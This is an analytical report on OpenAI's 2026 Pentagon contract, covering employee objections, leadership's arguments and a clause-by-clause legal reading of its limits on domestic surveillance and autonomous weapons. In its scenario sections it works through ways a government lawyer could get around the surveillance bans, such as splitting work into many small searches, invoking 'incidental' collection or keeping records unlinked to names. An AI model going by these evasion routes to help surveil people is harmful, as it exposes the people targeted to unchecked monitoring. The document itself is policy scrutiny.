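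The public responses to the new wording, several of which Zvi collects, show why Wang had a point, since people disagreed about the same few sentences. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the wording significantly improved the terms on surveillance. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, passed on the informal opinion of the head of a law firm, who thought it added little to the earlier text. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army who mentioned Wang's question in his reply, saw an improvement if both sides acted in good faith, but described how a hostile government lawyer could get around the wording. Bullock said the public was left to choose whether to trust OpenAI, and hoped its employees could see more.

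It isn't clear how many employees could read the full contract. A commenter on Barak's post asked whether he had read all of it, and argued that an outside party, or at least a large number of employees, should be able to. OpenAI said that government rules prevented it from publishing the full text because the contract was for a classified system. A ban on publication does not obviously rule out a confidential review by a lawyer with the right clearance.

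Brown, an OpenAI researcher, also spoke after the amendment. He acknowledged that the original wording had left legitimate questions open, and said he had decided to engage more in policy. For example, Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* that keeping the models out of one legal category of intelligence work would not automatically stop military agencies from analysing commercially available data under a different legal authority. Brown's position was milder than Gao's, since the parties can fix a gap in the wording. But his admission was notable because he was a current employee and OpenAI had been telling the public it was "confident" the deal could not enable mass surveillance of Americans.

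### What would have met the objections

To answer critics of the terms, the contract had to forbid something the law permits. The published parts of the original agreement had no such clause. The amendment seems to add one for commercially acquired data, and Mulligan also said that the defence intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, would need a separate contract modification before they could use OpenAI's services. These changes would have met much of the objection about surveillance, if the wording holds. Critics like Gao and Shoker had received nothing new on weapons. The Astral Codex Ten post suggests they could have asked for a definition of autonomous weapons that includes drones steered by a model in the cloud, and for a contract excerpt showing that OpenAI controls its own safeguards.

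No contract wording could have resolved Brundage's complaint about Anthropic. To address it fully, OpenAI would have had to refuse to sign while the Pentagon was punishing a competitor. Understanding AI argues only that OpenAI should have been candid about breaking ranks.

Meeting the objections to the process would have required the Pentagon to give up much less. Neither a review by independent lawyers nor the frank explanation to employees that Shoker wanted would have ruled out any military use. The review could also have helped settle the argument about the terms. Gao's charge would have been much weaker if the lawyers had found a clause that let OpenAI block lawful uses, and correct if they had found that other clauses cancelled the limits.

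Brown's turn to policy suggests he did not think better contract wording was enough. Kalinowski did not publicly ask for anything that could have persuaded her to stay. She wanted OpenAI to deliberate before committing, and it had already signed by the time she resigned.

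## The case for the agreement made by leaders and supporting staff

OpenAI's leaders began defending the deal to their staff before signing it. Altman made the case at an all-hands meeting on 27 February and then publicly on X the next evening, where Katrina Mulligan and Boaz Barak also answered questions. The Information reports that all three also tried to reassure worried colleagues. They gave four main reasons for the deal: the military needed capable models, an agreement could ease the government's conflict with AI companies, several layers of safeguards would protect better than usage policies alone, and less careful companies would do the work if OpenAI didn't. Altman also argued that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, a claim that would apply to any military contract.

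### The all-hands meeting of 27 February

The first meeting took place on Friday afternoon, just after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Goldman bases her account on a person who was there and on a summary of the meeting. Altman told staff that the government would let OpenAI build its own safety stack and would not force the company to make a model comply if it refused a task. He said OpenAI would choose which models to supply and where to run them, and that the government was willing to put OpenAI's red lines in the contract.

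An employee who heard this could reasonably have thought OpenAI was getting what the open letter had asked for. The promise about refusals was especially important, but it does not appear in the contract paragraphs OpenAI published the next day.

Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, and Mulligan also spoke. One of them said that Anthropic's relationship with the government had broken down because Amodei had offended the department's leaders, partly through blog posts that "the department got upset about". If so, OpenAI might have been able to get terms that Anthropic couldn't, without giving up anything important.

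Amodei explained the breakdown differently in a memo to his own staff, which leaked the following week. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, he wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump or praised him, and had supported AI regulation. Each company had an interest in its own version, but both agreed that bad relations were part of the problem. Amodei also wrote that near the end of the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing "bulk acquired data". The paragraphs OpenAI published from its original contract had no explicit limit of that kind, so better relations can't fully explain why OpenAI succeeded.

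Staff also heard that foreign surveillance had been the hardest issue for the leadership. Despite serious concern that AI-driven surveillance could threaten democracy, the leaders seemed to accept that governments will spy on their adversaries. They acknowledged the claim that national security officers "can't do their jobs" without such spying, and someone mentioned reports that China was already using AI models to target dissidents overseas.

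OpenAI's red line covers only domestic surveillance, so its leaders had no comparable limit to offer employees who worried about surveillance of people abroad. Altman wrote on X that he had accepted that the US military would do some surveillance of foreigners, "but I still don't like it", according to Gizmodo. The Chinese example helps the leaders' case because it suggests that the US faces adversaries who already use AI for spying, but it also shows how foreign surveillance can threaten people who oppose a government.

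### The question session on X

Kahn thought that some of the executives' posts that weekend were aimed at OpenAI's own employees. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* reports that Mulligan promised on Saturday that OpenAI would not ask employees to support Pentagon projects if they didn't want to. This would help an engineer who did not want to work alongside the military, but it would do less for a researcher who trains OpenAI's general models, since the Pentagon could use that work anyway.

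Mulligan also denied that OpenAI had signed for the money. She said the deal was worth a few million dollars, compared with revenue of more than $20 billion, and was "definitely not worth the cost of a PR blowup". On those figures, the contract's revenue alone was a poor reason to sign, but OpenAI could gain much more by replacing Anthropic across the government. The Decoder reports that several agencies, including the State Department, had begun to switch within days.

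Altman said that the government had not threatened OpenAI to get the deal, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). But he worried that a later dispute about what was legal could lead the Pentagon to label OpenAI a supply-chain risk too. He said OpenAI would turn the system off if the Pentagon broke the rules, but not because it disagreed with a particular lawful military decision.

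### The military's need for capable models

OpenAI's first stated reason for signing was that the military "absolutely needs strong AI models" as potential adversaries build AI into their own systems. On X, Altman asked people to consider how the AI industry looked to the Pentagon. He said companies had told officials that AI would be decisive in geopolitical conflict and that "China is rushing ahead", and had then refused to help and treated the officials as "kind of evil". He didn't think he would react well to that himself.

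The events of that weekend strengthened the argument. According to Zvi, Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model running on the military's classified networks, and Trump had just given agencies six months to stop using it. The US attacked Iran the next morning. Someone who thinks the armed forces should have good AI would want another company ready before the six months ran out.

Many of OpenAI's critics could agree with all of this, as Kalinowski's statement and Gold's interview suggest, and still object to the agreement's terms and haste.

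The military's need is a much weaker reason for signing on 27 February. The military was not about to lose Claude that weekend, and The Decoder reports that it was using Claude extensively in the Iran war. OpenAI's models were not yet ready for classified networks. On 4 March Connie LaRossa, the company's US national security policy lead, said that the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated", and implementation was to take three months. A few more weeks of negotiation would probably not have harmed the military much. The government had also created the shortage itself, since, according to Zvi, Anthropic was willing to continue under its existing contract.

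### Calming the conflict

Altman said the agreement was rushed because he wanted to "de-escalate the situation", which he considered dangerous for Anthropic, for competition and for the country. Kahn describes the wider fear that the government might nationalise an AI company, or force one to hand over technology on the government's terms.

It isn't obvious how signing a contract with one company would help another company that the government was punishing, but there is a plausible case that it could:

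- The Pentagon had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it. With another good supplier, it would have less need to do so.
- OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab, and to try to resolve things with Anthropic. A signed contract that included both "all lawful purposes" and some limits could have served as a model for a settlement.
- If the Pentagon could accept limits from OpenAI, it would be harder to argue that Anthropic was a security risk for requesting them.

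Zvi accepts much of this. In *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, he writes that the deal further weakened the legal arguments for the designation and removed the need for more confrontation. Altman also publicly called the designation "a very bad decision" and said he hoped the Pentagon would reverse it.

The most direct reply is that OpenAI had already weakened Anthropic's bargaining position before the deadline. *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*, in The Decoder, cites a New York Times report that Altman approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, one day after the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum. In a passage that Zvi quotes, the newspaper called the resulting framework Michael's "ace up his sleeve". The Pentagon did not extend the deadline, and Hegseth announced the designation 13 minutes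 after it passed.

Amodei thought this was deliberate. His memo accused Altman of "undercutting our public support" to make it easier for the administration to punish Anthropic. Zvi thinks it wasn't deliberate, and reports that OpenAI believed antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about the terms. That could explain why the two companies didn't coordinate, though OpenAI could still have waited.

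The Pentagon might have acted the same way without OpenAI, because it had also agreed that week to use xAI's Grok on classified networks. But Zvi says experts were unhappy with Grok's reliability and quality, so OpenAI's offer was probably more useful to the Pentagon as leverage.

Altman said on X that if the deal calmed relations between the Pentagon and the industry, "we will look like geniuses", and that if it didn't, people would keep calling OpenAI "rushed and uncareful". He said he had already seen promising signs. Amodei and Michael talked again the following week, but Fortune (2026) reports that Michael then posted that there was "no active" negotiation with Anthropic. It also reports that Amodei apologised for his memo.

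The dispute was still going on six months later. About a week after the August court ruling in Anthropic's favour, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026). Later that month, the appeals court upheld the parallel designation, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had enough grounds to see continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

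By Altman's own test, the deal did not work for Anthropic. He might answer that he was trying to "avoid a much worse outcome", as he wrote on 2 March, and that things would have been worse without the deal, which nobody can rule out. But OpenAI accepted a "rushed" deal in return for calm, and there was little sign of calm between the Pentagon and Anthropic in the following months.

### Several layers of safeguards

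Mulligan argued mainly that a usage policy is only a list of prohibited uses. "Usage policies, on their own, are not a guarantee of anything," she wrote. If officials broke a rule on a classified network, the supplier might never find out. OpenAI would therefore add its safety stack, cloud-only deployment and engineers with security clearances, so that another safeguard might stop a request if the first one failed.

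She also argued that OpenAI could improve these safeguards after signing. According to a LinkedIn post quoted by Slashdot, the contract would let the company make changes at its own discretion if its team found the models answering requests they should refuse. A fixed clause can't adapt in that way. Altman said that documents were important too, but that he would "rather rely on technical safeguards" if he could have only one.

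Mulligan also said that Anthropic's existing classified systems had "reduced or removed safety guardrails", which left usage policies as the main protection, and that OpenAI's agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work. Business Insider quotes Barak as saying that he didn't know all the details of Anthropic's earlier contract, but thought it "quite likely" that OpenAI's gave stronger guarantees against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons.

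Zvi disputes Mulligan's description. Drawing on public and private sources, he says Anthropic's model for classified work, Claude Gov, already refused some requests, and that Anthropic ran classifiers and had its own engineers working with the military. Its contract also explicitly prohibited domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without a human in the chain of decisions. If he is right, OpenAI was planning to do much of what Anthropic already did.

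Mulligan could still be right that OpenAI's agreement improves on Anthropic's in one important way, if it gives OpenAI a firm contractual right to control its safety stack. Zvi doesn't know whether Anthropic's contract guaranteed the company's right to run these safeguards or whether the Pentagon simply allowed them. The published paragraphs of OpenAI's agreement contain no such right. LaRossa also said the safeguards were still being negotiated, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could already have known that its arrangement was stronger.

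The comparison also left out the contract Anthropic had been trying to get. An employee who had signed the open letter wanted to know whether OpenAI could have held out for better terms alongside Anthropic. Showing that the new agreement was better than Anthropic's 2025 contract would not answer that question.

Barak addressed the February negotiations more directly when Miles Brundage questioned him on X. He said Anthropic's staff seemed to have had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", Kahn reports. He pointed out that a technology company will always depend to some extent on how the Pentagon interprets a contract. This is a fair point about any agreement with a powerful customer, especially one whose work is secret. But the wording still matters, because OpenAI needs the contract to protect its right to block requests and change its safeguards. A weak contract could therefore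 weaken the technical controls as well.

Amodei called such controls "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He gave no calculation for the percentages, so they are best read as an expression of strong doubt.

### Less careful suppliers

At the second all-hands meeting, on 3 March, Altman warned staff that another company, which he suggested could be xAI, might tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want," according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. By this reasoning, if OpenAI refused to take part, the military would still get AI, but from a supplier with fewer safeguards, so OpenAI would avoid complicity without preventing any misuse.

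This works only if the Pentagon prefers the careful supplier despite its restrictions. Gold reports that Altman told the meeting he hoped OpenAI would have the best models, so that the government would work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them".

The employees who wanted OpenAI on the Pentagon's unclassified platform had made a similar argument before the crisis, saying that Grok would otherwise gain an advantage. Albergotti cites one person familiar with the discussions, so his report shows that some staff held this view but not how many. The suppliers did differ, since xAI had loosened its model for that platform and OpenAI had not.

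The argument that OpenAI's involvement reduces misuse has an obvious weakness, because the agreement did not keep xAI out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had already made a deal to put Grok on its classified cloud. If OpenAI's model refused a request, an official could try Grok instead. Officials would be most likely to do this with the requests that OpenAI's safeguards are supposed to stop. OpenAI's involvement could still reduce misuse if Grok were much worse at those tasks, or if officials rarely bothered to switch.

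Tom's Guide notes that critics also said this reasoning could lead to a race to loosen limits. Each company can justify weaker terms by pointing to a competitor that might accept even weaker ones. "We Will Not Be Divided" had warned that the Pentagon was exploiting companies' fear that a competitor would give in. If OpenAI and Google had both held out with Anthropic, the Pentagon would have had to either rely on xAI or offer better terms. It might have chosen xAI, but it didn't have to choose once OpenAI agreed.

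The argument that xAI would take the work if OpenAI refused could justify almost any contract unless there is a point at which OpenAI would still refuse. Altman pledged on X that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, according to Semafor, which sets such a limit. The argument's value therefore depends on whether OpenAI would keep that promise when refusing might send the work to a competitor.

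### Barak's reluctant support

Barak gave the fullest defence by an employee outside the top leadership. He published *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* on his blog on 3 March and posted it on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He wrote that the opinions were his own. By then OpenAI had announced the amendment, so he was defending better terms than the ones Gao and McLaughlin had criticised.

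He wished another company would do such work, which is almost the opposite of arguing that OpenAI should do it because other suppliers would be less careful.

His main concern was that AI could help a government destroy democracy. He argued that authoritarian governments have needed many obedient officials, and that AI could replace them with agents that never leak information or disobey an illegal order. He imagined a US tax agency staffed by AI, which would let the agency's leaders investigate their political enemies on a huge scale. Even a well-behaved AI agent might not detect that someone had chosen its target for political reasons. Classified work increases the danger because secrecy makes abuse harder to discover.

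Barak saw the agreement, and the attention it had attracted, as a chance to make the industry take the danger of AI-enabled mass surveillance seriously. He wanted companies to measure and track that risk as they do the risks from bioweapons and cybersecurity, and to be public about the process even when the details were secret. He was also glad that the deal excluded the Pentagon's intelligence agencies for the time being, and said that OpenAI's leaders had committed to announcing any change.

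Barak thought that OpenAI's safeguards could work without being perfect, because mass surveillance has to happen on a large scale, so getting a single forbidden request past them would not achieve much. The best reply, from Amodei's memo, is that a model has no information about whether the data it is analysing comes from Americans, or how the customer obtained it. If each request looks like ordinary data analysis, a large number of requests may not look suspicious either.

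Barak also thought critics were spending too much time on the "legalese". To him, the contract was important for the shared understanding between OpenAI and the Pentagon about how the military would use the models. But a contract matters most when that understanding breaks down, and the Pentagon had just responded to a disagreement with Anthropic by trying to blacklist it. Barak himself called the possible blacklisting "terrible".

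Still, Barak was more cautious than OpenAI, which was "confident" that the Pentagon could not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. He wrote that it was too soon to "declare victory" and that the real test would be the safeguards OpenAI had yet to build. Noam Brown also backed the revised terms, but The Decoder reports that he wanted democratic processes to close the remaining gaps before intelligence agencies got access, so that the public would not have to trust the agencies or the AI companies.

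## Whether the contract text protects the red lines

OpenAI has published six sentences of the contract it signed on 27 February and two sentences of the 2 March amendment. The six from the original contract mostly repeat existing law and Pentagon policy, so they add little protection. The amendment seems to forbid some surveillance that is otherwise legal, though lawyers disagree about how much. The amendment contains nothing about weapons.

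### The original wording on surveillance

The text that OpenAI released on 28 February starts by permitting the Pentagon to use "the AI System for all lawful purposes". The use must also be consistent with "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols", but the published text doesn't specify whose protocols. OpenAI may have a right to block some lawful requests if the protocols include its own, but this phrase gives it no such right if they are only the Pentagon's.

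Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, concludes in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026) that the published excerpt gives OpenAI no free-standing right to prohibit lawful uses. She still sees some value in restating the law in a contract. If the Pentagon searched Americans' data illegally, OpenAI generally couldn't sue over violations of those people's constitutional rights, but it could claim a breach of its own agreement.

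For intelligence work, the Pentagon must handle "private information" in line with four authorities, and a separate sentence on domestic law enforcement cites a fifth:

- The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches and often requires the government to get a warrant.
- The National Security Act of 1947 created the CIA and still provides the basic framework for US intelligence.
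- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) regulates electronic spying for foreign intelligence, under the supervision of a special court.
- Executive Order 12333, a presidential order from 1981, governs the intelligence agencies and lets them collect communications outside the US.
- The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 restricts the use of the military to enforce domestic law.

The contract also refers to Pentagon directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". An official would struggle to meet that condition to profile the president's critics, but could meet it to look for a foreign spy's contacts. Understanding AI points out that the surveillance authorities the contract lists were all in force before 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the government was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans.

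One sentence comes closer to a red line by ruling out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* objects that almost any limit, such as a stated purpose, could make monitoring "constrained". Data that anyone can buy may not count as "private". The phrase "consistent with these authorities" also ties the ban to the laws under which agencies already buy such data.

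OpenAI's staff read the sentence much more broadly. Boaz Barak wrote that the agreement did not permit analysis of bulk data on Americans that was bought from brokers. Asked which clause prevented it, he replied that OpenAI and the Pentagon shared this interpretation. Katrina Mulligan told Transformer that "we can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets", but said the contract contained a binding prohibition on mass domestic surveillance. She didn't say where, and the phrase "mass domestic surveillance" does not appear in the published sentences. A shared interpretation can count in court, but OpenAI would have to prove that the Pentagon had shared it. That would be difficult, given reports that the Pentagon, in its talks with Anthropic, had insisted on being able to analyse this kind of data.

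### Weapons and high-stakes decisions

The contract's ban on independently directing autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Astral Codex Ten post reports no known statute specifically about autonomous weapons. That leaves Pentagon policy, mainly Directive 3000.09, which sets out how the department designs, tests and approves such weapons. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", which the government has called a flexible term whose meaning can vary between weapons and types of warfare.

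The contract's ban also applies only where "human control" is required, while the directive requires "human judgment". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that a commander who decides to launch an autonomous weapon has exercised judgment, even if nobody controls the weapon afterwards. On that reading, the directive would not require human control, and the ban would not apply.

The contract also requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the Pentagon deploys AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Testing could keep unreliable models out of weapons, which would address one of Dario Amodei's concerns, but it would not stop the Pentagon from using a model that passed.

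OpenAI's red line on high-stakes automated decisions has a similar weakness. The contract clause covers only decisions "that require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities". If no law or policy requires a person to approve a decision, the clause doesn't stop the model from making it. The clause would also do little to prevent "social credit" scoring, because a score can determine the outcome of a decision that a person still formally approves.

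Charlie Bullock, who welcomed the amendment, noted that it did not address weapons or claim to. OpenAI relies heavily on its cloud-only deployment for its confidence on weapons.

### What the amendment added

The new text rules out "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Unlike OpenAI's red line, this wording is not limited to mass surveillance, so in ordinary English it would also cover secretly following a single American. The amendment records the Pentagon's understanding that the wording prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the original wording would have left location, browsing and financial data from brokers "up for grabs".

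Like Bullock, Brad Carson thought the surveillance terms had improved, because a ban on using commercial datasets for intelligence would go beyond current law, which lets agencies freely analyse such data about Americans. In the post that Zvi reproduces, he then played an "evil" Pentagon lawyer looking for ways around the ban. The disagreement is about the meaning of a few phrases.

The amendment opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", followed by the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA. This wording could confirm that the ban fits with those laws, or it could limit the ban to surveillance they already forbid. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, thinks the structure of the agreement points to the narrower reading, which leaves the Pentagon to interpret its own limits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, is also sceptical,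 because the government has long interpreted surveillance law permissively and tried to keep courts from reviewing its interpretations.

The sentence about commercial data is a good argument against the narrower reading. Agencies can legally buy this data, so the sentence would have almost no effect if the amendment banned only illegal surveillance. Courts usually try to avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless.

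Tillipman worries that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may limit the ban to cases in which the Pentagon sets out to monitor Americans, excluding those in which information about them emerges from some other task. She argues that "intentionally" could "swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products or has procedures for handling them. EFF includes "deliberate" among what lawyers call "weasel words". The law firm head whose opinion Jeremy Howard relayed was surprised that the ban did not extend to recklessness or negligence. Under the published text, an officer who ignored an obvious risk of monitoring Americans might not have broken the contract.

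Carson found it odd that the contract uses the phrase "the Department understands" instead of simply stating that the limitation prohibits these things. The hostile lawyer he imagines would argue that this wording weakens the limitation. Zvi sees a benefit, because the Pentagon has put in writing an interpretation that OpenAI may be able to enforce. Zvi's view seems more convincing, since the Pentagon would have trouble persuading a court that it had never understood the limitation that way.

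Bullock was also puzzled that the Pentagon had accepted this language just after punishing Anthropic for requesting something very similar. He suggested that it might have objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's leaders. Alternatively, its lawyers may have thought the wording left the Pentagon enough freedom.

### If an agency buys phone location records

Suppose a defence agency buys a year of phone location records for an American city and asks the model to identify each phone's owner and build a profile of them, including where they live, where they worship and whom they meet.

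In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to get a person's location records from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wrote in a memo, quoted by Understanding AI, that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it could buy. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Nolan that buying such data is lawful, and that using AI to analyse huge amounts of it may in effect be mass surveillance.

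The original wording would probably allow the agency to do this. The agency would treat the purchase as lawful, so the general permission would apply. It could argue that records on sale to anyone are not "private information". Even if they were, it could state a foreign intelligence purpose, such as finding people who had met a foreign agent, and argue that this purpose and the choice of one city made the monitoring "constrained". The foreign intelligence requirement is the main obstacle. It might stop a purely political project, but many investigations could meet it.

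The agency would probably be in breach of the amended wording, because it is deliberately using commercially acquired information to follow Americans. Carson's hostile lawyer would reply that "surveillance" has a technical meaning in FISA, which covers intercepting communications but not analysing purchased data. That reading is hard to reconcile with a sentence that lists the use of purchased data as a way of carrying out the prohibited surveillance.

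Carson's argument about "tracking" and "monitoring" is stronger. He suggests that both words imply continuing activity, so a single search might count as neither. One of his examples is a search for who in Tulsa had a Samsung phone near a certain street on 2 March. An agency that reconstructed people's movements over a year would seem to be tracking them under almost any definition, but it could learn much of the same information by running many separate searches like Carson's. It might also argue that records labelled only with a device number are not "identifiable" until someone links them to a name.

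### If the target is a foreigner

Suppose a military unit intercepts the messages of a suspected arms dealer abroad. Some of them are to or from Americans. The unit asks the model to summarise the dealer's network, and the summary includes details about the Americans.

The law allows a lot of surveillance of Americans. Astral Codex Ten explains that the government may not seek Americans' communications in bulk but may keep those it obtains "incidentally" while looking for something else, for example by tapping an undersea cable. An agency can know in advance that this "incidental" collection will include Americans' messages. In some circumstances, the government can then search the resulting database for a specific American.

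The original contract would allow the unit to make the summary as long as it followed FISA, the executive order and the Pentagon's directives. The amendment probably would too, because the unit is deliberately monitoring the dealer and can describe what it learns about Americans as a by-product. Tillipman's and EFF's criticism of the word "intentionally" is strongest in this case.

The answer might change if the unit then asked the model for everything in the database about one of the Americans. The unit would be choosing an American as the subject, so "deliberate monitoring" seems a fair description. A government lawyer could still argue that the surveillance happened when the unit collected the messages, and that searching messages it already holds is a different activity. The published text doesn't settle this, because it doesn't define surveillance.

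Critics have a historical reason to worry about the amendment's use of "intentionally". In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "Not wittingly". A few months later, Snowden's documents showed that the NSA did collect such data. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* compares "intentionally" with Clapper's "wittingly", and quotes a former Pentagon official who called "intentionally" a "get out of jail free card".

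### Whether the contract excludes the NSA

When it announced the amendment, OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. Serving them would require a new agreement. According to Nolan, Mulligan also named the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. If this exclusion is binding, it greatly reduces the risk in both examples, because the DIA is known to have bought location records and the NSA specialises in intercepting communications.

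OpenAI describes the exclusion in its own words, but it does not appear in the contract clauses the company published. Carson, who co-founded a political fund that Anthropic partly finances, told The Intercept that he did not believe the exclusion was in the contract, partly because it would keep the models out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work in the Justice Department's National Security Division, said that a real restriction of this kind would be in the contract and not in a tweet.

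A more favourable explanation is that the contract excludes the intelligence agencies without naming them, by listing the organisations that may use the service. Sam Altman's remark that these agencies would need a "follow-on modification" is consistent with this. But OpenAI has not published a list of users, and "affirmed" could also describe an assurance that was never put into the contract.

It is also unclear which parts of the military the exclusion covers. Before the amendment, Mulligan had told Noam Brown that the contract did not cover intelligence work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs most work by the NSA and CIA. Military operations generally come under Title 10, and the DIA works under both. Jain told Nolan that excluding Title 50 work would narrow the possible uses but wouldn't "solve the problem", because a military agency could analyse similar data under Title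 10. Excluding the DIA as a whole would close part of that gap, but it would not necessarily stop a regional command from analysing purchased data with its own staff.

Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract to provide "AI platform training" to Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. The contract was active when the company announced the exclusion. Paul Nakasone, a member of OpenAI's board, previously led Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time. The contract does not contradict OpenAI's statement, because Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, but it shows that OpenAI could keep to the exclusion while working for an organisation with close ties to the NSA.

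### Whether later changes in the law would loosen the limits

OpenAI claims the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to follow the current standards even if the rules later changed. That would be a substantial protection, particularly for weapons, because the Pentagon can revise Directive 3000.09 without asking Congress.

The main evidence in the published text that the contract depends on a specific version of the directive is the date it gives, 25 January 2023. In Washington Technology, Tillipman calls this evidence limited and says she would want wording such as "as in effect on" a given date to be sure. The date appears in the sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. Fixing the 2023 directive might therefore preserve only the testing requirement.

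The claim is weaker still for surveillance. The years 1947 and 1978 are only part of the laws' names. If they fixed the wording, the contract would apply FISA as Congress passed it in 1978, without decades of amendments, rather than the law "as it exists today". The 2 March text refers simply to "applicable laws". Jain said nothing OpenAI had released would prevent later changes to the policies.

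Mulligan said that OpenAI had intended "lawful" to refer to the law as it stood at signing. Astral Codex Ten and the expert it consulted considered this a very unusual way to read a contract, and pointed out that the opening permission has no date. If the Pentagon loosened its weapons policy, the general permission would expand while any fixed limit stayed the same, and the two sides would have to argue about which applied. Zvi reports that almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected OpenAI's claim.

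The ban on using commercial data may be more durable, because it describes the activity itself. A new law that made it easier to buy such data would not obviously change the ban, unless a court read "consistent with applicable laws" as limiting the whole amendment.

### What OpenAI could do about a violation

OpenAI wrote that, "as with any contract", it could terminate if the government broke the terms. But Tillipman explains that under the standard federal rules, a contractor in a dispute typically has to keep working and seek compensation later, while the government can end the contract whenever it chooses. Those rules don't cover "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. Under one of these, the contractor has only the dispute and termination rights it negotiated.

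In March, Tillipman complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed which type of agreement it had signed. It may be an other transaction agreement, since GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* identifies the company's 2025 award as one, and The Intercept describes the classified contract of 27 February as an update to that deal. OpenAI may therefore have stronger termination rights than an ordinary contractor, but only if it negotiated them, and it has not published the termination terms.

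Even a strong right to terminate has limited use. Tillipman notes that the misuse would already have happened, and that the company could respond only by withdrawing the technology entirely. The government might also block the withdrawal. She cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, officials would have used government powers to keep it running until they had a replacement. Termination is also risky because the contract's wording is unclear. If a court disagreed with OpenAI about what "deliberate" means, OpenAI could be the party in breach.

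OpenAI would not need to go to court if its model could refuse the request. In an abstract published by her university, Tillipman (2026) suggests that the company's control over its cloud systems and safeguards might restrict the Pentagon more than the explicit terms Anthropic wanted. This is probably the best legal argument for OpenAI's approach, but it depends on whether the contract lets those safeguards block a lawful use, which is unclear from the published text. According to Zvi, both sides in the Anthropic negotiations cared about the wording because they believed that designing safeguards to refuse lawful requests would breach an "all lawful use" term. He thinks OpenAI's amendment helps, because a written ban on domestic surveillance gives the company a basis for building matching safeguards.

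The Pentagon may disagree. In January, Hegseth instructed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks the instruction could reasonably apply to technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

### What remains unpublished

Mulligan at first promised a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the terms. On 3 March she told a critic on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Bullock thought it made sense that a defence contractor couldn't publish its contract, and noted that Anthropic had not published its own.

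The most important release since then came from The Intercept's lawsuit. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the 27 February document that The Intercept obtained. That section could let OpenAI run its safeguards as it likes, or let the Pentagon override them. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified contracts, so this doesn't show that OpenAI got better terms. The government also blacked out the text under the heading about "OpenAI Mission Models", where the disputed draft had a request for "minimal refusal rates".

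The Intercept's reports do not mention a signed copy of the 2 March amendment. Axios reported at the time that the parties had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected all three red lines, but he did not supply the wording.

Rozenshtein offered two explanations in March for OpenAI's confusing account of the contract. Either the company knew its red lines were "fake", or it understood the contract differently from the Pentagon. The published sentences aren't enough to tell whether either is right. To find out, a lawyer would need to see at least how the contract defines "surveillance", which terms take priority when two conflict, who may use the system, and what "System Oversight" allows each side to do.

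## Whether OpenAI's technical controls can enforce the limits

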